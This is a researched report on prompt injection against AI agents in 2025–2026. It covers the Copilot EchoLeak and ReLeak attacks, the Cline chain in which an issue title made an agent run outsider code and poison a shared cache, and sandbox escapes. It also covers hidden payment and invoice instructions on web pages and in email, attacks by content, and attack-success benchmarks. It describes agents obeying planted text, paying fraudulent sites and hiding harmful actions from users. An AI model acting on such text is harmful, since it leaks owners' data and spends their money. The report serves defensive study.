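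### Microsoft's rating and fix

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had begun to address it by April and completed the fix in May. It made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's advisory and Aim Labs' account both appeared on June 11.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the ratings behind this score. An attacker could exploit the flaw over a network without an account or any action by the user. Microsoft rated the possible loss of confidentiality as high, the possible damage to the accuracy of data as low, and the possible disruption to the service as none. The score describes how easy and how harmful an attack would be, not how many attacks took place.

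The copy of the advisory in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists "Exploited: No" and states that Microsoft had fully mitigated the flaw and was publishing the notice for transparency. Ravia goes further, reporting that Microsoft "has confirmed that no customers were affected". Aim Labs said only that it was not aware of any affected customers.

### What the disclosure can establish

Aim Labs showed that the attack was possible against a product companies were using, with Microsoft's safeguards switched on. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw was real by rating and fixing it. This is stronger evidence about a product than a test of the model alone would be.

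But the disclosure does not show how often such attacks are tried or how often they succeed. Ravia gives no attack success rate, and a working demonstration may follow many failed attempts. A lack of customer complaints would not reveal much either, since victims would probably have noticed nothing. Microsoft was better placed to look for past attacks because it ran the servers, but a one-word entry in an advisory does not show how it searched or what it could have missed.

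Security firms have a commercial reason to emphasize what they find, and Ravia's account ends by recommending protective software that Aim Labs had developed in response. Ravia also calls EchoLeak the first practical attack on an application built on a language model. Willison (2025) saw it as an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products, in which a model puts private data into a link. Ravia argues that EchoLeak was new because earlier attacks needed the user to direct the assistant to a hostile document, or could extract only limited kinds of data. The two views are compatible, since EchoLeak used a known method to extract data but did not depend on a mistake by the user.

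### The same weakness in 2026

On December 3, 2026, the same team, by then part of Cato Networks, announced three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cato had bought Aim Security in September 2025. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) presented the attacks as a sequel to EchoLeak.

According to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, all three began as EchoLeak had. An outsider sent an email, it stayed unread, and Copilot retrieved it when the employee asked an ordinary work question. Microsoft's defenses against planted instructions did not stop any of them. The attacks differed in how the data left:

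- In one, Copilot put the data into the address of an image, and Microsoft's Bing service passed it on when the browser loaded the image. Microsoft fixed this on November 15.
- Another used Copilot's ability to create documents. Copilot saved a file containing a link that carried the data, and the data left when Microsoft's own systems later processed the file. Microsoft fixed this on November 11.
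- The last used Copilot's ability to run program code. The code was supposed to run in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to the network, but the researchers got around the restriction. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, at 8.6, and fixed it on September 17.

Cato had reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20 and knew of no affected customers. As with EchoLeak, the lack of known cases doesn't show how often anyone had tried such an attack.

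The 2025 fix had therefore blocked particular ways of sending data out, but an outsider's email could still enter the prompt and direct the model. Copilot had also gained new abilities since then, and the attacks through saved files and program code relied on them. The team concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Its evidence supports that judgment for Copilot. But the same researchers found all four attacks in a product they knew well, so the results are weak evidence about other workplace assistants.

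## The GitHub issue that reached a Cline software release

Unlike EchoLeak, which had no known victims, a February 2026 attack on Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, reached the public. Someone published an unauthorized version of Cline's software, and people downloaded it about 4,000 times before the company withdrew it. The attacker probably got in through the title of a GitHub issue, a public message that an AI agent had the job of reading.

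Cline keeps its code on GitHub, a website where programmers store software and work on it together. Anyone with a GitHub account can report a bug or request a feature by opening an "issue" on a project's public page. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the company added an agent on December 21, 2025 to sort these issues. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and ran whenever someone opened an issue, without approval from anyone at Cline.

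### From an issue to a release

The agent ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs on temporary machines when something happens in a project. Companies use it to test code and to build and publish releases. Microsoft (2026) points out that a machine running such a job may hold publishing tokens and cloud credentials alongside text from issues.

Cline had given the sorting agent few formal permissions. It could read the code and edit issues but not change the code, and its job did not have the credentials for publishing software. However, it could run programs on the temporary machine, so an outsider who got it to run a program of their choice would control that machine.

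That machine shared a cache with Cline's other jobs. A cache is a store of components that jobs save so that they don't have to download them again. One of the other jobs published a test version of Cline's software every night. It took components from the cache, and it held the publishing tokens, which work like passwords for releasing software under Cline's name. An attack could therefore proceed in five steps:

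1. An outsider opens an issue with a planted request in its title.
2. The sorting agent reads the title and runs the outsider's program.
3. The program puts altered components into the shared cache.
4. The nightly job loads these components, which copy its publishing tokens.
5. The outsider publishes a version of Cline with a stolen token, and users install it.

The nightly tokens could also publish ordinary releases. On npm, the registry where programmers download Cline's command-line program, each token belongs to a package, and Cline used the same package for both kinds of release.

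Anyone could write an issue, and the agent that read it ran beside systems that could publish software. Cline concluded that its setup was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on the machine.

The instruction hierarchy offered little protection here because the job inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt, next to Cline's instructions. The title therefore had the authority of a user message rather than that of a tool result.

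### Khan's test and the attacker's issue

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness in late December. Khan writes in *Clinejection* that he or she tested it on a copy of Cline's project, where the agent ran the researcher's code in every attempt, but does not say how many attempts there were. The test covered only the first two steps. For the rest, Khan relied on the public settings of Cline's jobs and on experience with a tool Khan had written for altering GitHub caches.

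Khan reported the problem to Cline on January 1, 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. Khan tried again on January 8, January 18 and February 7, and received only a ticket number.

Khan's test copy was public during this time, and somebody else apparently found it. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used an archive of GitHub activity to reconstruct what happened next. On January 28, an account with a name resembling one of GitHub's own copied Cline's project. Twelve minutes later, it opened an issue on the real project, with a title modeled on Khan's tests. About five minutes later, it closed the issue and renamed it "user error". Khan denies owning the account or testing on Cline's own project.

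The evidence for the later steps is less direct:

| Link in the chain | What Khan demonstrated | What is known of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Public issue | Opened test issues on a copy of the project | An archive preserved the issue on the real project |
| Sorting agent | Claude ran Khan's code | Bargury recovered the planted request, but not the program it led to |
| Cache and nightly job | Not tested at Cline | Nightly jobs failed from January 31 to February 3, leaving traces typical of Khan's cache tool |
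| Publishing token | Not taken | Someone used a valid token on February 17 |
| Users' computers | Not touched | About 4,000 downloads of the unauthorized version |

Bargury is highly confident that the owner of that account carried out the whole attack. The order of events fits this, but it is an inference that the token was stolen and that the same person opened the issue and published the release. Cline explains how an attacker could have obtained the token, but attributes the release only to "a third party".

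### The token that stayed valid

Khan published the details on February 9. Within 30 minutes Cline removed the sorting agent and began replacing its tokens. It replaced the tokens for two code-editor extension stores, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff then checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not display the exposed one.

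The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for npm and one of the extension stores. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied on February 11 that it had revoked all the old tokens and found no unauthorized releases.

Six days later, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official security advisory, shows that Cline published a corrected version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the unauthorized one as deprecated at 11:30. Cline also revoked the right token that day.

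Cline had told Khan that its process for production releases required a maintainer's approval, but anyone with a token could publish without going through that process. Cline had also adopted a safer method, in which npm accepts a release from the company's build system using a credential that soon expires. But Plate (2026) concluded in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* that Cline had apparently not switched off the older method.

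Releases made by the safer method carry a signed provenance record that links them to their source code, but version 2.3.0 had none. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity noticed the missing record and flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. The record's absence could alert anyone who checked for it, but npm still delivered the package to everyone else.

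### What users received

The unauthorized version added one step, which installed another program called OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a legitimate AI agent that runs on a person's own computer and can be given wide access to files and commands. Cline compared the release with the previous version and found the main program identical. It reported that nobody had accessed user data.

Security firms disagreed about the danger. Likhith warned that OpenClaw runs a permanent background service that could give an attacker lasting access to the machine. Plate found that this release neither installed nor started the service, and thought the attack was more like a prank. Plate's finding better reflects the actual harm because it concerns what this release did rather than what OpenClaw can do once someone has set it up.

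The official advisory rates the severity as low, while Bargury thinks it should be as high as possible. The low rating fits what the attacker installed, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords, which supports Bargury's view. Nobody has established the motive. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a researcher hunting for flaws, partly because the same account had probed another company's test project a day earlier.

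StepSecurity's figure of 4,000 counts downloads, not people or computers. Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to February 17, an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. The attacker therefore got roughly the number of downloads Cline normally gets in eight hours, without having to persuade anyone to install anything. These users had never seen the issue or dealt with the agent that read it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft's security team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

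Khan had feared a larger attack through Cline's extension for code editors, which had passed 5 million installations. Many editors update their extensions automatically. Cline checked every version published since December 21 and found no unauthorized release of the extension.

### Similar agents at Datadog and OpenAI

Ten days after the Cline release, an outsider also tried to use GitHub issues to attack Datadog, a monitoring software company. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe the attempt in *When an AI agent came knocking*. An account that claimed to be an autonomous AI agent opened two issues on one of Datadog's public projects, both containing instructions for the Claude-based agent that sorted the company's issues. One set of instructions was to label every open issue, and the other was to change a file listing who was responsible for the code. The agent recognized both as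 attacks and continued with its work.

The wording may partly explain the refusals, since these issues openly told the agent to ignore its instructions, whereas the title at Cline presented the planted request as part of the task. Two refusals are also weak evidence that an agent would resist a determined attacker, who can keep opening issues. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

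Datadog's stronger protection came from the controls around the agent. The company concluded that even an outsider who ran code through the sorting job could not have reached sensitive secrets or put code into the project. Some of these defenses faced a real attack that morning, when the same account exploited an ordinary programming flaw in another Datadog project. The account added a harmless change to a side copy of the code, but Datadog's rules kept it from altering the main version. Both companies let an agent read strangers' issues, but only Cline's setup had a path from that agent to a publishing token.

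Other companies have had such a path too. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes an attack that started from the agent that labeled issues for OpenAI's Codex. The researchers escaped the agent's sandbox, tampered with a cache and gained control over what OpenAI could publish as its npm package. They disclosed this in November 2026 with OpenAI's permission. Cline's case differed because the company left a warning unanswered for almost six weeks and then failed to revoke the token, and because an outsider actually published a release.

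Agents of this kind are common. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 files on GitHub in September 2026 that set up automated jobs with Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers attacked agents from four providers in real but temporary GitHub projects, with no human approval before each run. At least one serious attack worked against every provider. In some of the worst attacks, the outsider proposed a code change instead of using an issue. The change included an instruction file for the agent, and the agent loaded the file as if the project's owners had written it.

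Their results also show why testing the model alone would miss much of the danger. Of 69 possible attack routes, 14 worked on the real service. AgentDojo, which simulates an agent's tools, wrongly classed 10 of those 14 as safe. In some cases the model followed the planted text in the simulation, but the simulated machine lacked the credentials that GitHub leaves on a real one.

### What Cline changed

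Cline removed the sorting agent, which ended both its exposure to strangers' text and its ability to act. The company's other changes limit what an intruder could reach through a different job. Jobs that hold publishing credentials no longer use the shared cache, and npm releases no longer rely on long-lived tokens. When staff replace a credential, they must now test that the old one has stopped working.

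Cline has not ruled out using AI for this work again. It says any future automation will have read-only access and will not be able to run commands. An agent with those limits could not repeat the attack through the cache, but if it sorted public issues, it would still read text that anyone with a GitHub account can post.

Read access alone can be enough for an agent to cause harm if it covers private material. Levi's *GitLost* describes how an outsider could post an issue on an organization's public project and get an agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows to reveal data from the organization's private projects. Cline's main project is public, so a read-only agent confined to it would have less to reveal.

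## Hidden instructions on public web pages and in invoices

Whoever opened the issue at Cline wrote it for one company's agent. Other people put instructions on public web pages for any agent to read, or email them to several companies at once. They usually hide the instructions from people but leave them readable by software. Several teams that searched for such text in 2026 found a great deal of it, written for purposes ranging from jokes to theft, but very little evidence that any agent had obeyed it.

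### Searching the web

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves copies of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. A simple search for phrases typical of prompt injection mostly found articles about prompt injection, so Google worked in three stages. A program picked out pages with known phrases, Google's Gemini model judged whether the text fit the page's subject, and people reviewed the results.

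Some authors were playing pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Others wanted AI summaries of their pages to include helpful context. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors, and some site owners tried to keep agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data, and others to delete the files of anyone using an AI assistant. Google thought most of these authors were experimenting or joking, and it did not report that any agent had obeyed.

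The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, so the rise could have been from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The archive's size also varies from month to month, and Google does not say whether it adjusted for this. The figure suggests growing interest in such attacks, but it cannot show how common they are.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, did publish their counts. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases, and then checked the matches for false alarms. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions, which the researchers sorted by purpose. Some instructions had more than one:

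| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the agent, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop the reuse of personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Replace the agent's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The sites' own operators had planted 78% of the instructions. Many of them seem to have been trying to protect their content from AI systems that collect it, rather than to steal from anyone. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained a planted instruction then, so a scan mostly finds text that has been there for some time.

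Khodayari and colleagues also asked 13 models to summarize 100 of these pages. The models followed the planted instruction in less than 2% of runs, but the test covered only how they read a page, not what a complete agent would do.

### Unit 42's twelve cases

In March 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases from the data its systems collect. In four, the author wanted an agent to spend money by subscribing to a paid plan, making a donation, buying running shoes or sending $5,000 to an online payment account. Two contained orders to destroy data, and one of these was also meant to crash the computer.

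The other six were less direct. One promoted a site impersonating a well-known betting company, and another was meant to produce only positive reviews of a spa. One requested a company's contact details, and one was meant to make recruitment software rate a candidate as extremely qualified. The last two would only have made an agent produce nonsense or an extremely long answer.

In December 2025, Unit 42 also found a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an ad reviewer in use, and it did not report that any agent had obeyed the instructions in the twelve numbered cases.

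Unit 42 could rarely see whether an attack had worked, so it rated each case by what the attacker apparently wanted. The request for contact details in the footer of a personal website therefore received the highest rating, "critical". That rating describes the damage that would result if an agent with access to the information obeyed, even if no such agent ever visited the page.

### Websites that ask agents to pay

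Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, examines two fraudulent websites in detail. Zscaler is another security company. The first site was a trap for agents that help programmers, and it was meant to work as follows:

1. An agent searches for help with a particular software library. The attacker has filled the site with search terms so that it appears near the top of the results.
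2. The agent opens what looks like the library's documentation.
3. Text that software reads and people do not see presents a $3 license as the way to fix an error, and directs the agent to buy one.
4. The agent pays by card or sends a similar amount in the cryptocurrency ether.
5. The site produces a fake license key, so the agent appears to have solved the problem.

The purchase looks like part of the owner's task. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attacker may have chosen sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' usual spending limits. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so it could cheat programmers directly as well. Zscaler found ten GitHub projects from the same source that linked to similar sites.

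It is not clear whether any agent paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the amount requested on the site. Zscaler thinks these payments may have come from earlier attacks. Card payments would not appear in the wallet, so its records cannot rule out victims. Zscaler also tested 26 models in an agent that could browse and make payments, and 4 of them paid. The agent was told to work independently and had no spending limit, but it had no real money.

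The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency. Its hidden text was meant to make models describe the fake site as the official one and rank it first in answers about DeBank. An agent that obeyed might send its owner to the fraudulent site, though it would not lose any money itself.

### An invoice with a request for the agent

Attackers at first aimed hidden text in emails mainly at security software. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025, in which hidden text directed AI scanners to classify the email as harmless. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, Scholten and Filar (2026) reported that attacks on security tools still made up almost all the prompt injections their company, Sublime Security, was seeing in June 2026.

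*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) summarizes Sublime's findings on a campaign aimed at agents that handle email, which Sublime found on October 22. The emails went mostly to financial controllers, the managers who oversee a company's accounts. The sender posed as the controller's chief executive or a co-founder and attached an invoice for about $88,000, supposedly from a cybersecurity company. An invented chain of replies made the request look like part of an existing conversation, and a supposed 10% discount was about to expire.

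The controller could not see the rest of the message, a request to forward the email and its attachment to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same company. To do this, an agent needs only permission to forward mail. The accounts department would then receive the invoice from the controller's mailbox instead of a stranger's, which could make it more convincing. A person or an automated process would still have to pay the invoice.

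Sublime's software detected the campaign from several signs, including the hidden text, the fabricated conversation and a request for money from a new sender. When the company tested several models, some never mentioned the hidden request, some included it in their summaries and some recommended reporting the email. Trent does not mention any agent that forwarded a message or say how many emails the attacker sent.

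The visible part of the email was an ordinary fraud. Microsoft (2026) had described a campaign in September that sent over a million emails with forged messages from chief executives and requests for payments of nearly $50,000. A company that paid the $88,000 invoice could not tell from the payment alone that an agent had been involved, because the visible message might have deceived the controller. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda had found emails outside this campaign that also target both people and AI assistants.

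### Why a count of instructions is not a count of victims

For a planted instruction to harm someone, an agent has to open the page that contains it, the agent's software has to pass the text to the model, and the model has to follow the instruction. The agent must also be able to carry out the request, with no spending limit or person blocking it.

Suppose 1,000 pages contain a request for payment, and agents that can pay visit each page ten times, making 10,000 visits. If the software passes on the text in half of those visits, the model obeys in 2% of these cases, and 10% of the agents that obey can pay without approval, the result is

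10,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 10 payments.

A single page with a million visits would lead to 1,000 payments at the same rates. These numbers are invented, but they show that visits and permissions can matter far more than the number of pages. None of the scans measured visits or permissions.

A scan can also miss dangerous pages. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, and searches for known phrases can miss instructions in unusual wording or other languages. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a site could show its instructions only to AI agents and send an ordinary page to everyone else. As with EchoLeak, the small number of known victims is weak evidence that few exist.

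Still, confirmed cases seem to be rare. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) put the number of confirmed victims of prompt injection at a handful in May. Darktrace sells email security, so it has no obvious reason to play down the threat. Planted text has led to harm elsewhere, as in the Cline release and the theft involving the agents Grok and Bankr, but none of the reports on web pages and invoices identifies an agent that obeyed such text outside a test.

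Firms that sell protection have useful evidence because they can examine private email and other traffic that public archives do not contain. But they find only what passes through their own systems and what their detectors are built to catch. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2% of Unit 42's detections. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, the closest category, instructions to run harmful commands, made up about 1%. The two teams defined their categories differently, but a gap this large suggests that how they collected their data also affected the results. Unit 42 does not give the total behind its percentages, so readers cannot work out how many pages it found.

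The firms' cases also overlap, so adding up their totals would count some sites twice. Unit 42 and Zscaler both list the site with the running shoes. A third security company, Forcepoint, published ten cases in April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Forcepoint's list of sites, as reproduced in OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), includes one from Unit 42's $5,000 case.

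Commercial interest may also explain why Zscaler wrote that its tests showed "measurable real-world impact", although they took place in a closed environment without real money. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) goes further and says that the two campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler had not documented any loss by an agent or its owner.

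### Misleading an agent without an instruction

All these searches looked for instructions to AI systems. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that an attacker does not need them. The paper, presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP, defines an attack by content as one that misleads an agent with false, biased or incomplete information.

Suppose an owner asks a purchasing agent to buy the most reliable kettle under $60. The agent reads in a review that one kettle survived two years of daily use, while its main rival leaked within a month. The first kettle's manufacturer invented both results. The agent buys that kettle, following only its owner's instruction. The owner wanted it to act on reviews, and the false review changed which kettle seemed most reliable.

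Schlichtkrull compares two advertisements for £100 airline tickets. One tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper, an instruction that a detector could find. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. An agent looking for cheap tickets should probably accept this offer if the promise is true, but the same words are an attack if it is false.

A detector of hidden commands looks for signs such as text addressed to an AI system, an attempt to change its task, or words that people cannot see. The kettle review has none of these, and an honest reviewer could have written the same sentences about a good kettle. The two reviews would differ only in whether anyone had tested the kettles, which no detector can learn from the text alone. The scans of the web would miss the review for the same reason, so their counts do not measure how common attacks by content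 are.

An agent that distrusted every page would avoid the trick but could not do the shopping. Schlichtkrull therefore regards being open to persuasion as useful, and proposes that agents check important claims as a human fact-checker would. An agent would choose which claims to check, look for independent evidence, investigate the source, decide what to believe and explain the decision to its user. Because these checks take extra time and money, the agent would skip claims that matter little.

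Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 invented cases covering charity, finance, health care, law, politics and useless products. Each model had to decide whether to include a misleading document in a summary for its user. On average, the models included 88.6% of the documents. The lowest rate was 61.7%, for Claude Sonnet 4. The models included nearly every fake charity appeal and 98.2% of the documents about useless products.

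Schlichtkrull then added a sentence refuting the document, a critical description of its source, or both. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 90% to 45% with the refutation, to 25% with the description and to 6.7% with both. The description worked better than the refutation in all 19 models.

These results probably overstate how well fact-checking would work in practice. Schlichtkrull supplied the correct evidence, but a real agent would have to find it. The best automated fact-checkers at the time judged only 60% to 65% of real claims correctly. Every document in the test was misleading, so the results do not show how often the same warnings would make a model reject something true. The models date from 2025. Including a document in a summary is a smaller step than spending money because of it.

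Zscaler's tests with a real website offer some support. None of the 26 models accepted the fake DeBank site when they could compare it with the official one. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it in another.

Real frauds can combine false claims with instructions. On Zscaler's first site, the claim that a license would fix the error was false, and an agent that believed it might have bought one without being told to. The $88,000 invoice would also still be a fraud without the hidden request. A filter that deletes hidden text would not remove the false claims in either case.

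Some people already write false content for automated buyers, a practice Schlichtkrull calls "botbait". When resellers were charging high prices for scarce graphics cards in 2025, people posted fake eBay listings to trick the bots that were buying the cards. They included warnings in the listings telling human readers not to buy.

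## Public competitions and laboratory tests of current models

Scans of the web only count planted instructions. To measure how often agents obey them, researchers give a model planted text many times and record what it does. In results published in 2026, one model obeyed about one planted text in a thousand, while another, tested in a browser without its safeguards, obeyed almost one in three. The rate depends on the model, who wrote the attacks, what the agent was doing and which safeguards were on.

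### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, invited the public to attack agents in a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

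In 18 of the 41 scenarios, the agent used tools for work such as shopping or health care. In 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario started partway through a conversation in which a user had given the agent an ordinary task. The participant wrote text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email or a code comment, and the agent then took its turn. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to check for urgent emails, and the participant controlled part of a marketing email. The participant's aim was to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

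In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. A program checked the action by comparing the agent's tool calls with the target. A language model then scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always included concealment, and every score had to be above 7. Nine scenarios used only one of these two checks.

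The published rates count only attempts in which the agent took the harmful action and its reply also met the criteria, so they are lower than the rates at which agents obeyed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. Its reply met the criteria in about half of those cases, which gives its official attack success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest official rate, 0.5%, but its reply met the criteria in only about a quarter of the cases where it took the harmful action. If an agent sends a file to a stranger and admits it afterward, its owner finds out, but the stranger still has the file.

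Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that used tools, 3.1% against those that operated a screen, and 2.5% against those that wrote code. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more than general ability.

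Some of the companies whose models were tested also sponsored the competition, and several of their employees co-wrote the paper. However, Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, so nobody could deliberately spare a particular company's models. Most models faced a similar number of attackers, between 130 and 160.

The participants knew more than most real attackers would, because they could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. That is reasonable for an average attempt, but a skilled attacker could do better than average. Participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and the rest, many of them presumably experiments, count as failures.

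The researchers also sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. Text that imitated the model's own reasoning succeeded most often, at 4.3%, which fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found inside models. But the difference from the 3.2% average is small, and a few participants who used one strategy heavily could have affected it.

### Attacks that carried over to other models

Gray Swan took 2,679 of the successful attacks and reran them against all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model.

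How well an attack carried over to other models depended on which model it had first worked on. The 44 attacks in the set that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against every other model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker can therefore develop a text against the most resistant model available and expect it to work on many others, but developing one against a weak model is much less useful.

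Some texts also worked in many scenarios. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded in 21 scenarios and against 9 models. Dziemian and colleagues see this as a sign that the models share a weakness, perhaps in how developers train them to follow instructions. They gave the full set of attacks to the British and American government institutes that test AI, and published only 95, none of which had worked on a closed model.

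### Newer models in the developers' system cards

That competition tested models from 2025. Results for newer models come mainly from system cards, in which developers report their tests of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, gives results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from later rounds of the competition. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models, across 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

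The table compares these results with earlier ones that VentureBeat took from the system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. "Safeguards" here means protections against prompt injection that Anthropic adds around the model.

| Model | Setting | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | Off | 0.1% on one attempt, 1.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | Off | 0.4% on one attempt, 4.8% within 15 |
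| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Off | 31.5% per attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | On | 0.5% per attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | Off | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | On | 57.1% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | Off | 0% within 200 |

Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it operated a computer through its screen. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time in that setting, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools. During these tests, Anthropic left on its separate filters for dangerous biology and hacking requests, which redirected 23% of the runs to the older Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded about equally often whichever model answered, so the redirection does not explain the low rates.

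Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among other companies' models on the same benchmark, at 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Gray Swan probably reached the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

OpenAI tests its models with attacks written by an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in the August 2026 results, planted text succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, while direct attacks by a user succeeded in about 0.05%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% against planted text in October, which would mean that about 2.9% of attacks succeeded, and 99.99% against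 direct attacks. These models therefore still resist direct attacks by users much better than text planted by outsiders.

These figures do not cover the models that followed in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews Claude Fable 5.2's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

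The Gray Swan benchmark replays a fixed list of attacks, which makes it easy to compare models. But a real attacker can revise a failed attack and try again, so a defense that blocks every attack on the list can still fail against a new version of one of them.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers), adapting their methods to each defense. The papers that introduced most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests had used attacks written before each defense existed.

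Anthropic's results show a milder version of the same effect. In July 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. By September, Anthropic's report had added 9 scenarios and 670 attacks, and the same model's rate had risen to 4.8%. The new attacks are the likelier reason for the rise, although Anthropic had also begun running the tests with its other filters on.

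Anthropic also leaves out models that participants attacked directly in the recent competitions, because those models usually do worse on the benchmark than models nobody had a chance to attack. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that the 1.0% for Fable 5.1 measures its resistance to attacks developed against other models. Someone who spent three weeks attacking Fable 5.1 itself would probably succeed more often.

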